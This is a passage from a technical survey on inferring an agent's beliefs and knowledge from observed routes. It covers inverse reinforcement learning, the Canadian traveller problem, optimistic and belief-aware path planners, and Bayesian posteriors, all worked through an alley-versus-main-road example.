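The most direct way to tell them apart is to know the agent's preferences in advance. If a courier is paid per delivery and cares only about distance, we can rule out dislike as an explanation, and one trip by the main road again gives a 0.955 probability of ignorance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that infers what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The inference works because we can reasonably assume that the players want to win.

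The observer also needs to know the agent's goal, or have good evidence of it. An agent that takes the main road may be going to a shop there. For this reason, *What do you know?* assumes that the observer knows the goal.

Observing trips to several goals on one map helps distinguish ignorance from dislike, even when the observer doesn't know the agent's costs exactly. Suppose the alley also leads to a library, which is 4 away by the alley and 20 by the main road. An agent whose dislike of the alley adds 4 to its cost would take it almost every time, because the total is 8 by the alley and 20 by the main road. An agent unaware of the alley would walk the full 20. Dislike could explain that choice only if it added at least 16. An agent that doesn't know about the alley misses large savings as well as small ones, whereas an agent that dislikes it should take it once the saving is large enough.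 The comparison assumes that the dislike stays the same from trip to trip and that the agent doesn't discover the alley in between.

The agent's own discoveries can serve the same purpose as the guide who showed it the alley. Suppose it walks 3 units into a side street, finds it blocked, and returns to take the main road. An agent that knew about the blockage would gain nothing by walking the 6 extra units, and with β = 1 it would choose this detour over going straight to the main road with a probability of about 0.002. A false belief that the street was open easily explains the detour. A preference for that particular street would also explain it, but the observer would need some reason to suspect one.

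### Beliefs about what actions do

An agent can know the whole map and still be wrong about how its own actions work. A driver on an icy road, for instance, may brake too late because she misjudges how the car will respond. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring such beliefs. The method holds the reward function fixed by using training tasks with known goals, and assumes that the user chooses actions by softmax. It then searches for the dynamics (the rules for what each action leads to) under which the user's actions make the most sense.

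If the user always heads for the same target, this search has a useless solution, in which the user believes every action leads straight to the target. That belief would explain any action. Observing the user pursue several goals rules this solution out, because one set of beliefs then has to explain the actions for all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the user's beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce.

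They tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid where any of the 49 squares could be the goal. The simulated user had mixed up the controls, so that the "left" button might move it down. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of goals increased. The task was much easier when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Restricting beliefs to possible outcomes helped in some tests with uniform confusion but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

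Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to learn what the user wanted in a new task. A standard method, which assumed that the user understood the controls, failed to learn the right rewards. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together did better than chance, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. This fits the alley example, where dislike and ignorance are hard to tell apart from one trip, but fairly easy once the observer has established one of them from other evidence.

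In the experiment with people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, with nine possible landing sites. Their actions best matched a version of the game that ran slower than the real one. Reddy and colleagues used this to build an assistant that worked out where the player expected each action to lead and chose the action that would really lead there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

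The inferred beliefs were clearly useful, but their usefulness is indirect evidence that the players held them. Nobody could check what the players expected, and a player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might look as if she expected a slower game. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help many players whatever they believed.

### Inferring beliefs and costs together

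Often the observer has no training tasks with known rewards. A laboratory animal, for example, can't report how hard it is willing to work for food. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) therefore infers the agent's beliefs and preferences together. It assumes that the agent understands the structure of its task and plans nearly optimally, but may have the wrong values for the task's parameters. It also assumes that the observer sees both what the agent does and what it perceives.

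Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears in each box and disappears at certain rates, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest. The researchers gave it false beliefs. For example, it assumed that food appeared in the first box at a rate of 0.2 per time step, when the true rate was 0.15. They also gave it private penalties of 0.3 for pressing a button and 0.2 for each move, in units of one food reward. From 5,000 time steps, the method estimated the assumed rates and the penalties, and tracked the animal's changing belief about each box.

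The estimates were close to the true values, and the errors partly cancelled out. Wu and colleagues report a mismatch in which an expectation of more food goes with a higher cost of pressing the button. An animal that expects more food should open the boxes more often, but a higher cost brings the number of attempts back down. When they simulated a second animal with the estimated values, it behaved much like the first, with similar frequencies of actions and similar waits between button presses. They present this as a success, which it is for predicting behaviour, but it also means that two animals with somewhat different beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart from what they do. Wu and colleagues expect the errors to shrink with more data.

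*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends the approach to tasks with continuous movement. The method first trains artificial agents with many combinations of beliefs and rewards, then searches for the combination that best explains the observed behaviour. It recovered the beliefs and rewards of a simulated agent, but the paper did not apply it to real behaviour.

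In both methods, the observer knows a good deal about what the agent perceives or does. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues assume that the observer sees only the agent's movements. They fix the general form of the agent's costs, movements and perception, and infer the parameters, such as how noisy the agent's perception is and how much it minds effort.

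One of Straub and colleagues' tests is close to the alley problem. An agent in a dark room has to reach a target, and the only light is some distance from the target. The further the agent is from the light, the less accurately it perceives its own position. It walks to the light first to locate itself, then goes to the target. An observer could explain this detour by poor perception in the dark or by a liking for the light. The model includes both, with σ for perceptual noise and c for the liking. The researchers simulated 100 trajectories of an agent with perceptual noise but no liking for the light (σ = 0.2, c = 0), and their method recovered values close to both. Estimates from a comparison method that did not model the agent's perception implied that the agent liked being on that side of the room.

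Perceptual noise probably leaves traces that a preference does not. An agent that misjudges its position makes errors and corrects them, so its paths vary more, and the method uses this variation as evidence. A single smooth path to the light would provide much less of this evidence.

The results were more mixed over 100 settings of the light task. The method fairly accurately recovered the perceptual noise, which the comparison method failed to recover. But the two were about equally good at estimating the liking for the light, and the comparison method was better at locating the target. The method did much better in the other tasks. When a simulated walker with noisy perception headed for a target, the method's median error was 31% of the true value, against 199% for the comparison method. All the data came from simulations, even for the two tasks that Straub and colleagues call human behavioural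 tasks.

The method is also hard to apply to knowledge of a map. It represents a belief as a single best guess with some spread around it. That suits a walker's belief about their position, but not about whether a gate is locked, because there is no sensible guess halfway between locked and unlocked. Straub and colleagues expect their method to be inaccurate for beliefs with several peaks. They also warn that explanations become more ambiguous as the number of unknown quantities grows, and a map has at least one unknown for each passage.

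### When the observer knows less than the agent

An observer will sometimes call an agent ignorant for acting on information that the observer lacks. Suppose the council locks the alley on one day in ten and puts a notice at the start of the route, but the observer's records don't show this. An agent that knows the alley and doesn't dislike it now takes the main road with probability 0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.143. With equal priors for "unaware" and "knows", one trip by the main road should give a posterior of 0.875 for "unaware", but an observer who doesn't know about the notice will calculate 0.955.

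*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in medical records. In its example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The records omit blood pressure, so a standard method would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, although every decision was right.

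Their method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to make sense. It first finds the one reward function that best explains all the recorded behaviour. It then keeps that function fixed and adjusts the rewards for each patient's case, or each trip, by the smallest amount that makes the actions look nearly optimal. The total size of these adjustments measures the missing information. The method can represent an observation missing from the records as a change in reward because the two can have the same effect on behaviour.

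In a simulated navigation task, an agent turned left or right at a central point because of a signal that the observer couldn't see. The standard method predicted its actions around that point with 67.9% accuracy, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The size of the adjustment followed the amount of hidden information and not the number of turns:

| What the observer couldn't see | Average size of adjustment |
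|---|---|
| One signal that decides one turn | 1.2 |
| One signal that decides two turns | 1.1 |
| Two separate signals, one for each turn | 2.7 |

Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions about low blood pressure in intensive care. The average adjustment was 13.66 with time as the only input and 5.63 with all 14 recorded clinical measurements added. The remainder may reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or it may reflect mistakes or differences of opinion between doctors. The method can't separate these explanations because it assumes, as Benac and colleagues acknowledge, that the doctors are experts who choose nearly optimally. An observer who trusts the records more than the doctors would read the same data as evidence of error.

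## How does a traveller plan with an incomplete map?

A traveller with an incomplete map can plan in two main ways. It can work out in advance what to do about everything it might find, which gives the shortest trip on average but takes too much computation on a large map. Or it can assume that the passages it is unsure of are open, set off on the shortest route, and plan again when it finds one blocked. The second way takes little computation but can lead to long detours, so researchers often improve it by treating uncertain passages as longer than they are.

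An observer needs a planner like this as a forward model to calculate how likely an agent is to take the main road when it is unsure about the gate in the alley.

### The Canadian traveller problem

Computer scientists study this kind of planning as the Canadian traveller problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991. The name reportedly comes from Canadian drivers who found roads blocked by snow. *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (Fried, Shimony and colleagues, 2012) describes the version in which the traveller has a graph of junctions and passages and knows each passage's length and the probability that it is blocked. The blockages are fixed before the trip and do not change, but the traveller learns whether a passage is blocked only on reaching one of its ends. The task is to find the policy with the lowest expected distance to the goal.

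A policy here is a set of instructions that depend on what the traveller sees, such as "try the alley, and if the gate is locked, come back and take the main road". Finding the best policy is difficult, though it is easy to find one that always reaches the goal. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) gives the trivial example of depth-first search, in which the traveller goes down each branch and backs out of dead ends.

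The problem covers doubt but not unawareness. The traveller may not know whether a passage is open, but it knows that the passage exists.

The problem is also a POMDP. The state consists of the traveller's position, which it knows, and the status of every passage, which it knows only in part. Each action is a move along a passage, with a penalty equal to the passage's length. At the next junction, the traveller observes the status of the passages that meet there. Its belief is a probability distribution over the possible maps.

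With n uncertain passages there are 2ⁿ possible maps, and the number of beliefs the traveller could hold grows even faster. If its observations are reliable, its belief depends only on what it believed at the start and what it has seen since. Each uncertain passage is either not yet seen, seen open, or seen blocked, which allows up to 3ⁿ beliefs, or 59,049 for ten uncertain passages and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Some of these beliefs may be impossible to reach on a particular map, but a complete policy needs an instruction for every belief that can occur, at every junction where it can occur.

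Fried and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete when each road has some probability of being blocked. This means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method for such problems stays fast as they grow. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had already shown PSPACE-completeness for a version in which an adversary chooses the blockages, but they had only a weaker result for the version with probabilities.

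The proof turns a logic puzzle into a map. The traveller sets some of the puzzle's variables by choosing between two branches, and chance sets the others by blocking one branch of a pair. From each branch the traveller can see certain distant passages, which serve as clues. Near the goal are two final passages, exactly one of which is open, and the traveller can be sure which one only if it has seen a clue for every condition in the puzzle. If it can satisfy the puzzle whichever branches are blocked, it can reach the goal by a route of zero length. Otherwise it does better to take a short direct road from the start. The best first step therefore depends on whether the puzzle can be solved. Fried and colleagues first built such a map with linked blockages, then added structures so that the proof also works when every passage is blocked independently.

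Planning is much easier on some maps. If the routes from start to goal share no junctions on the way, as with the alley and the main road, the traveller can find the best policy quickly. But if the traveller can also spend effort checking distant passages, planning becomes hard even on these maps.

### The optimistic planner

The optimistic planner avoids the problem of having too many beliefs by planning for only one possible map at a time:

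1. Treat every passage of unknown status as open.
2. Find the shortest route from the current position to the goal.
3. Follow it, and note the status of each passage that comes into view.
4. If a passage on the route is blocked, delete it from the map and go back to step 2.

Each return to step 2 removes at least one passage, and the number of passages is finite, so the traveller reaches the goal if any open route exists. Step 2 is an ordinary shortest-path search, and a program can often repair its previous answer instead of starting again. Discoveries are also easy to handle, because an unaware agent that notices the alley adds it to its map and plans again.

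The guarantee depends on stationary obstacles and reliable observations. In the more general case of robots that plan over their beliefs, *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) warns that optimism can prevent a planner from ever finding a valid plan.

A planner can also be pessimistic and treat everything unknown as blocked. *FLAP* (2026), which is about vehicles moving through unmapped space, notes that optimism can lead to collisions, while pessimism makes a vehicle overly cautious and can trap it in dead ends. A pessimist that knows about the alley but hasn't checked the gate will take the main road every time, and so will an agent that has never heard of the alley, so an observer can't tell them apart by their routes.

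### How far wrong optimism can go

The competitive ratio, the usual measure of a planner's worst case, is the distance the planner walks divided by the shortest possible distance for someone who knew all the blockages. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) reviews the known results for maps with at most k blocked passages. Westphal proved that for any planner that doesn't choose at random, there is a map on which the ratio is at least 2k + 1.

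To see why, imagine k + 1 separate roads of equal length to the goal, all but one blocked just before the end. An unlucky traveller walks nearly the full length of k roads and back before trying the open one, so it covers nearly 2k + 1 lengths when one would have been enough.

A strategy called Reposition achieves this ratio on every map. The traveller takes the shortest route that might be open and, after meeting a blockage, returns to the start before trying again. No route the traveller tries is longer than the best open route, so each failed attempt adds at most twice the best distance. At most k attempts fail before one succeeds.

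Although the optimistic planner replans from where it stands instead of walking back to the start, its ratio can grow exponentially with k on general maps. On a grid of equal streets, it stays within a factor of 3 when there are few blockages compared with the distance to the goal. Chernyshev and colleagues show what can happen with more blockages.

In the example, the goal is three blocks east of the start. The traveller walks one block east and finds two streets blocked, the one ahead and the one to the south. It goes north to the next street, finds the way east blocked there too, and continues north until it can go east. With k blocked streets, it walks 2(k − 1) + 3 blocks to reach the goal, which is 41 blocks when k = 20. A detour south from the start would have taken 5 blocks.

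Each decision the planner makes looks right on its map. After it has gone i blocks north, the route over the next street up would take i + 4 more blocks if it were open, and the route round the south would take i + 6. Going north always looks two blocks shorter, so the planner never turns back.

Chernyshev and colleagues designed a strategy that does better on grids without large holes. It limits the distance the traveller can cover and doubles the limit each time the traveller reaches it, which stops the traveller from going too far in one direction. The ratio then grows only with the square root of k, and they prove that no deterministic strategy can improve on this rate. If the streets have unequal lengths or the grid has large holes, the ratio again grows in proportion to k in the worst case.

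These bounds assume the worst possible blockages. On an ordinary trip, an optimistic traveller may find everything open and walk the shortest route. An observer usually cares more about how a traveller weighs a plausible risk than about the worst case.

### Putting a price on doubt

Suppose the alley is blocked with probability p, and the traveller can see this only from a point 3 steps in. If the alley is open, trying it costs 4. If it is blocked, the traveller walks 3 steps in, 3 steps back and 7 along the main road, which makes 13. On average, trying the alley costs

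4 × (1 − p) + 13 × p = 4 + 9p.

The distance by the main road is always 7. An exact planner, which minimises the expected distance, therefore tries the alley when 4 + 9p is less than 7, or when p is below 1/3.

The plain optimistic planner tries the alley whatever p is. A simple way to make it more careful is to add a penalty c to a route's length for each passage the traveller is unsure of. The alley then counts as 4 + c, and the planner tries it when c is below 3. If c = 9p, the penalty equals the expected extra length from a failed attempt, and the planner makes the same choice as one that minimises expected length, for every p.

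We can now calculate the missing likelihood. With softmax choice and β = 1, an agent that is unsure about the alley takes the main road with probability 1 / (1 + e^(3 − c)):

| Probability that the alley is blocked | Uncertainty cost, c = 9p | P(main road) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.231 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.818 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.985 |

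An agent that strongly suspects the gate is locked behaves almost like one that is unaware of the alley. An uncertainty penalty of 4 has the same effect on this choice as a dislike of 4, which gave a probability of 0.731 in the earlier example. Their effects differ once the agent has seen that the alley is open, because this removes the uncertainty penalty but not the dislike.

### Why no fixed cost is enough

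The rule c = 9p depends on this particular map. The 9 is the 6 steps wasted in the alley plus the 3 extra steps the main road takes. On another map the number would be different, and a larger map contains many such places.

It doesn't help if every uncertain gate is equally likely to be locked. In the examples below, each gate is locked with probability 1/2, the alley is 4 long and the main road is 7:

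| Gates in the alley | Average cost of trying it | Best choice | Uncertainty cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gate, seen 3 steps in | 8.5 | Main road | Above 3 |
| One gate, seen 1 step in | 6.5 | Alley | Below 3 |
| Two gates side by side, seen 3 steps in | 6.25 | Alley | Below 3 |

In the second row, the traveller discovers a locked gate early and wastes only 2 steps. In the third, either gate leads to the goal, so the traveller turns back only if both are locked, which happens one time in four. A planner with a fixed uncertainty penalty c treats all three alleys alike, because every route through them has a length of 4 and passes one uncertain gate. The planner therefore gets at least one of the three wrong, whatever the value of c.

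An uncertainty cost also can't give the traveller a reason to go and look. Suppose the traveller can see the single gate, 3 steps in, from a wall near the start, and walking to the wall and back adds 1 to the trip's length. The gate is equally likely to be open or locked, and the trip's total length is 5 if it is open and 8 if it is locked. The average of 6.5 is better than the main road's 7 and the average of 8.5 for trying the alley without looking first. But a planner that only adds costs to passages will never choose the detour to the wall, because the same route without it is always shorter.

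### The Blindfolded Traveller's Problem

In the alley, the traveller has to walk into a passage to discover that it is blocked, whereas in the Canadian traveller problem this is visible from the junction. We can fit the alley into that problem by adding a junction 3 steps in. Some versions of the problem already include late discovery. In *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026), for example, a ground robot working with a drone detects a blockage only when it reaches the damaged point.

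In *The Blindfolded Robot*, Saund, Choudhury and colleagues developed such a version, the Blindfolded Traveller's Problem, for robot arms that reach into places they can't see, such as the back of a refrigerator. Each passage has a length w, and if it is blocked, the obstacle is a fraction η of the way along. A traveller that reaches the obstacle has to return to where it was, which adds 2ηw to its route. For the alley, w is 4 and η is 0.75, which gives the 6 wasted steps.

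The traveller starts with a joint probability for all blockages and their positions, so what it learns about one passage can change its beliefs about others. This matters for a robot arm because a single shelf can block many movements. The journal version, *The Blindfolded Traveler's Problem* (Saund, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), formulates the problem as a POMDP and proves that it is NP-complete if the traveller's prior lists every possible map. That list may be exponentially long, so the problem is not necessarily easier than the Canadian problem.

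Their planner, called Collision Measure, replaces the length of each passage with

w − α × log P(open),

where α sets how much doubt counts. A passage that is certainly open keeps its length, and one that is certainly blocked becomes infinitely long. The planner finds the shortest route with these lengths, attempts the first passage on it, updates its beliefs and repeats. This is an optimistic planner with an uncertainty cost that depends on the probability. With natural logarithms and α = 7.4, it makes the same choices as the exact planner in the original alley for every value of p.

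The logarithm is justified because it lets a shortest-path algorithm approximate a good rule for choosing routes. If a traveller always returns to the start after a failure, choosing the route with the lowest ratio of length to probability of being open gives an expected travel distance at most four times the best possible. Shortest-path algorithms can't minimise this ratio, but they can minimise a sum, and the logarithm turns the probabilities of separate passages into a sum that roughly stands in for the ratio.

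In tests on simulated and real robot arms, Collision Measure had a lower cost than the optimistic planner in 19 of 24 experiments. With the belief-tracking method that Saund and colleagues recommend, its cost was lower in all 11 comparisons and was on average 37% of the optimistic planner's. However, Collision Measure treats passages as independent when it adds up their costs, and it ignores the cost of a failure. With α still at 7.4, it would avoid all three alleys in the table above, although two of them are worth trying.

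Saund and colleagues also describe how a different simplification can fail. It assumes that the traveller will know the whole map after its next move. A traveller that plans this way can walk back and forth between two junctions forever if, at each one, it expects to do better from the other.

### Shortest paths informed by beliefs

Several planners from 2025 and 2026 try to capture more of what an exact planner would consider while still avoiding a plan for every contingency. Parimi, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty*, plan for teams of robots in places such as warehouses, where a fallen pallet may block an aisle. They give each uncertain step the cost

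b × 1 + (1 − b) × detour,

where b is the estimated probability that the step is possible, and the detour is the length of the shortest way round it.

This rule gives the exact answer on the alley map. The uncertain part is the last step of the alley, beyond the gate, and the detour around it is 3 steps back plus 7 along the main road. The expected length of that part is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p, so with the 3 steps before the gate, the alley's expected length is 4 + 9p. For the alley with a gate 1 step in, however, the rule gives 8.5 instead of the true 6.5, so the planner would wrongly take the main road. The rule overestimates because it measures the detour to the far end of the uncertain step, which runs from 1 to 2 steps in. That detour passes the goal and goes 2 steps back up the alley, whereas a real traveller would stop at the goal.

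The rule also fails when the detour may be blocked too. With two gates side by side, each gate is a detour of length 1 round the other, so the rule gives the alley a cost of 4 however likely the gates are to be locked. If each is locked with probability 0.9, the true average cost is about 11.3 and the traveller should take the main road. Parimi and colleagues therefore describe their cost as a local substitute for the exact expected cost.

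Their planner also updates its beliefs about places it hasn't seen. If a robot finds one spot blocked, the planner lowers its estimate that nearby spots are open, and other robots may change course before they see anything themselves. In simulations with ten robots on small maps where 30% of locations were uncertain, its total cost was 3.6% above what a team with full information would have achieved, compared with 9.4% for an optimistic planner. The figure was 14.9% for an earlier planner that uses a fixed penalty, though that planner also resolves conflicts between robots differently. When all the uncertain locations were in fact open, the optimistic planner matched the best possible result and the belief-based one was 2.9% worse, because it sent robots around locations that might have been blocked.

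None of this gives a robot a reason to go out of its way to look. *Navigating in Uncertain Environments with Heterogeneous Visibility* (Lee and Ornik, 2026) adds a reason by improving a route's score for each useful passage the robot would see from it. To find the useful passages, the program places imaginary obstacles on the shortest route, finds a new shortest route, and repeats this many times. Passages that appear on many of these routes count as useful.

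They tested it on a grid with high ground that is expensive to climb but gives a view of the narrow corridors below, some of which may be blocked:

| Planner | Average cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 43.75 | 2.5 ms |
| Lee and Ornik's, with a reward for seeing more | 36.0 | 94 ms |
| One that considers every possible map | 34.0 | 11,083 ms |

Planning with the reward captured most of the benefit of considering every map and took less than a hundredth of the time. However, someone has to choose the size of the reward, and Lee and Ornik tested their planner at its best setting. In *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, Zhou and Ceyhan (2025) similarly object that planners that penalize risky routes need tuning by hand and perform very differently from one problem to another. Zhou and Ceyhan's planner learns a policy from simulations instead.

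Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, prove that the right costs can make a shortest-path search exact in a related problem, where a robot knows the map but sometimes slips sideways. The right cost for a move is the expected cost of reaching the goal if the robot makes that move, minus the expected cost of reaching it from the place where the robot means to land. If none of the right costs is negative, Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, returns the best policy. Calculating these costs requires already having the solution, so Arief and colleagues start with estimates and improve them by running the search repeatedly. Their robot always knows its full situation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a traveller who is unsure about a gate, because the right costs would then change with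 the traveller's beliefs.

An observer has another reason to prefer a fast planner, because inverse planning reruns the forward model for every knowledge state under consideration. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 knowledge states would take the optimistic planner 25 seconds and the planner that considers every map about 31 hours. *What do you know?* therefore uses an approximate forward model, which is optimistic about what the agent only partly knows but still accounts for its uncertainty. The model has to predict the route that a person with the agent's knowledge would take, even if that isn't the best route.

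## How is a knowledge state inferred from a single trajectory?

An observer infers a knowledge state by applying Bayes' rule to every knowledge state the agent could have started with. The observer calculates the probability of the route one step at a time, because the agent learns about the map as it moves.

An agent that walks into a dead end learns something there, so no single fixed set of beliefs explains its whole trip. *What do you know?* therefore describes an agent that heads for a goal in a partly known environment and updates its plan as it learns more. Schultheis (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, describes the forward model as a shortest-path search with an additional cost for uncertainty, which makes it a kind of optimistic planner. The equations below give a general form of such a model and may differ in detail from those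 in the paper.

### From a starting state to a posterior

The observer knows the true map and the agent's goal, so a shortcut not taken is evidence about the agent's knowledge rather than its goal. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, a simulated drone flies a roundabout path near a walled enclosure with an open bottom, which suggests its goal is outside. An observer who knew the goal was inside would conclude that the drone did not know about the opening.

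Let K₀ be the agent's knowledge state before the trip. It labels each passage "open", "blocked", "unsure" or "unaware". The labels record what the agent believes, so a blocked passage can be labeled "open". With n passages there are 4ⁿ possible starting states, which is more than a million for ten passages.

The simplest **prior** treats the passages as independent:

P(K₀) = π₁(k₁) × π₂(k₂) × … × πₙ(kₙ)

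Here kₑ is the label of passage e, and πₑ(kₑ) is the probability that the agent starts with that label. The observer might give "open" a high probability for main roads and a lower one for back alleys.

The **update** describes what the agent learns. Call its positions x₁, x₂, …, x_T, where x₁ is the start. After looking around from x_t, its knowledge of passage e is

K_t(e) = the true status of e, if the agent can see it from x_t; otherwise K_{t−1}(e).

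Robot planners keep similar records. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (2019) represents a robot's situation by its location, the passages it knows to be open or blocked, and the passages whose status it doesn't know. To estimate a trip's length, the program draws one possible layout of the building at random and simulates a robot discovering it as it moves. An observer runs a similar simulation, but keeps the layout fixed and varies what the agent knows at the start.

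Because the observer knows the map and sees the agent's positions, each K₀ leads to exactly one K₁, one K₂ and so on. The observer therefore only has to consider different starting states. If the agent could overlook things, as the student in the food-truck model sometimes does, the observer would also have to average over what the agent might have noticed.

For the **choice** at each step, let C_t(j) be the cost of going to a neighbouring point j and then taking the shortest route from j to the goal. The agent calculates this on its own map, K_t, with uncertainty costs included. With softmax choice,

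P(x_{t+1} = j | x_t, K_t) = exp(−β × C_t(j)) / sum of exp(−β × C_t(i)) over all neighbours i on the agent's map.

The **likelihood** of the trajectory is the product of these probabilities:

P(x₂, …, x_T | x₁, K₀) = P(x₂ | x₁, K₁) × P(x₃ | x₂, K₂) × … × P(x_T | x_{T−1}, K_{T−1})

The **posterior** is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

P(K₀ | x₁, …, x_T) ∝ P(K₀) × P(x₂, …, x_T | x₁, K₀)

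The observer can compute the product only if it can calculate the probabilities of the planner's choices. It can't do this for the planner that controls the simulated drone, which makes thousands of random choices internally, so the probability of any particular path is an integral too difficult to compute.

### Walking into a dead end

Suppose the alley is blocked, and the agent can see the blockage only from 3 steps in. The agent enters the alley, reaches the blockage, turns back and takes the main road.

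An agent that already knew about the block would walk 13 units in all instead of 7, so with β = 1 it enters with probability 1 / (1 + e⁶) = 0.0025. One that thinks the alley is open enters with probability 0.953, as before. If it is unsure and adds an uncertainty cost of 2, the alley counts as 6, and the probability is 0.731. An unaware agent has no alley on its map to enter. From equal priors:

| What the agent believed about the alley | P(enters) | Posterior |
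|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| Open | 0.953 | 0.565 |
| Unsure | 0.731 | 0.434 |
| Unaware | 0 | 0 |

The trip nearly rules out that the agent knew about the block, but it hardly separates a false belief that the alley was open from doubt, because the alley was attractive enough to try in either case. The trip separates the two better when the doubt is stronger. An uncertainty cost of 2 corresponds to a block probability of about 0.22, by the rule c = 9p from the alley map. If the agent thinks the alley is as likely to be blocked as open, the cost is 4.5, and the posterior for "unsure" falls to 0.16.

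A smaller saving would also separate confident agents from unsure ones better, because an agent that risks a dead end to save little distance probably doesn't expect one. If the main road were 5 units long instead of 7, a confident agent would still enter with probability 0.731, but an unsure one with an uncertainty penalty of 2 would enter with probability only 0.269. The posterior for "open" would then be 0.73.

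The posterior of 0 for "unaware" depends on the update rule, which assumes that an agent that has never heard of the alley can stand at the start without noticing the entrance. If such an agent instead noticed the entrance half the time and then took the alley to be open, it would enter with probability 0.476, and the posterior for "unaware" would rise to 0.22. An observer inferring awareness therefore has to decide what an agent would notice in passing, and this assumption can matter as much as the prior.

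### What later steps add

Once the agent has seen the block, it knows the alley is blocked, so its behavior no longer depends on whether it had thought the alley was open or had been unsure. The model predicts the same walk back and the same choice of the main road in both cases. These steps multiply both likelihoods by the same amount, which cancels in the posterior, so the probabilities stay at 0.565 and 0.434 for the rest of the trip.

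The observer can tell much more about what the agent knows at the end of the trip than about what it knew at the start. The observer can be sure that the agent now knows about the block, provided that it doesn't forget. The prediction of the next trip depends on this final knowledge state.

On a larger map, the later steps still provide evidence about other passages. Suppose there is also an open footpath of length 5 from the start to the goal. The agent enters the alley, comes back and takes the main road, although the footpath would have saved it 2 units. Let it start out either thinking the alley open or unsure about it, and either knowing the footpath or unaware of it, with equal priors for the four combinations. Ignoring the tiny chance that the agent walks back into the alley, the two choices have these probabilities:

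| Alley | Footpath | P(tries the alley first) | P(then takes the main road) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unaware | 0.953 | 1 | 0.530 |
| Open | Knows | 0.705 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| Unsure | Unaware | 0.731 | 1 | 0.407 |
| Unsure | Knows | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.016 |

The posterior probability that the agent didn't know the footpath is 0.94. Most of the evidence for this comes from the agent's second choice, the first it makes when the alley is not an option.

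The second choice also lowers the probability that the agent thought the alley was open, from 0.63 after the first choice alone to 0.58. This happens even though the agent's earlier belief about the alley doesn't affect how likely the second choice was. An agent that knew about the footpath would have had a good alternative, so it would probably have tried the alley only if it was confident the alley was open. An agent that ignores the footpath probably didn't know about it, so its attempt at the alley is weaker evidence of confidence. A later step is therefore informative about the alley whenever it is informative about what other routes the agent was choosing between.

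### Does the agent reconsider at every step?

In the equations above, the agent chooses afresh at every point. If the observer divides the alley into single steps, an agent that is sure the alley is open has a 0.12 probability of turning round after the first step, and again after the second, although it has learned nothing new. The model exaggerates how often people change their minds for no reason, and dividing the path more finely makes this worse. One remedy is to count choices only at junctions and where the agent learns something, as in the dead-end example.

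Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that makes a plan, follows it, and replans only when it reaches the end of the plan or a situation the plan didn't anticipate. They note that this lets the agent cope with some errors in its own model of the environment, which an agent with a wrong map needs to do.

They use the model to infer goals, but the formula works in the same way for knowledge. Since the observer sees only the movements, the plans are hidden too, and the observer has to add up the probabilities of all the plans that could have produced the trajectory. With the goal given and the starting knowledge unknown, and with exact observations, their posterior becomes

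P(K₀ | trajectory) ∝ P(K₀) × sum over sequences of plans of ∏ P(action at t | plan at t) × P(plan at t | plan at t − 1, K_t, goal).

In the alley, only one plan fits the first part of the trip and only one fits the second, so the sum makes no difference. On a street grid, an agent that walks three blocks north may be following any of the many plans that begin that way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agents also have a limited capacity to plan. Each time they plan, they draw a random limit on how many situations to examine, and when they reach it they set off towards the most promising one they have found. In one example, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its first key on a door that brings it closer, without realising that it needs two other keys to reach the gem, and gets stuck. Nothing was hidden from this agent, so it failed because it didn't plan far enough ahead.

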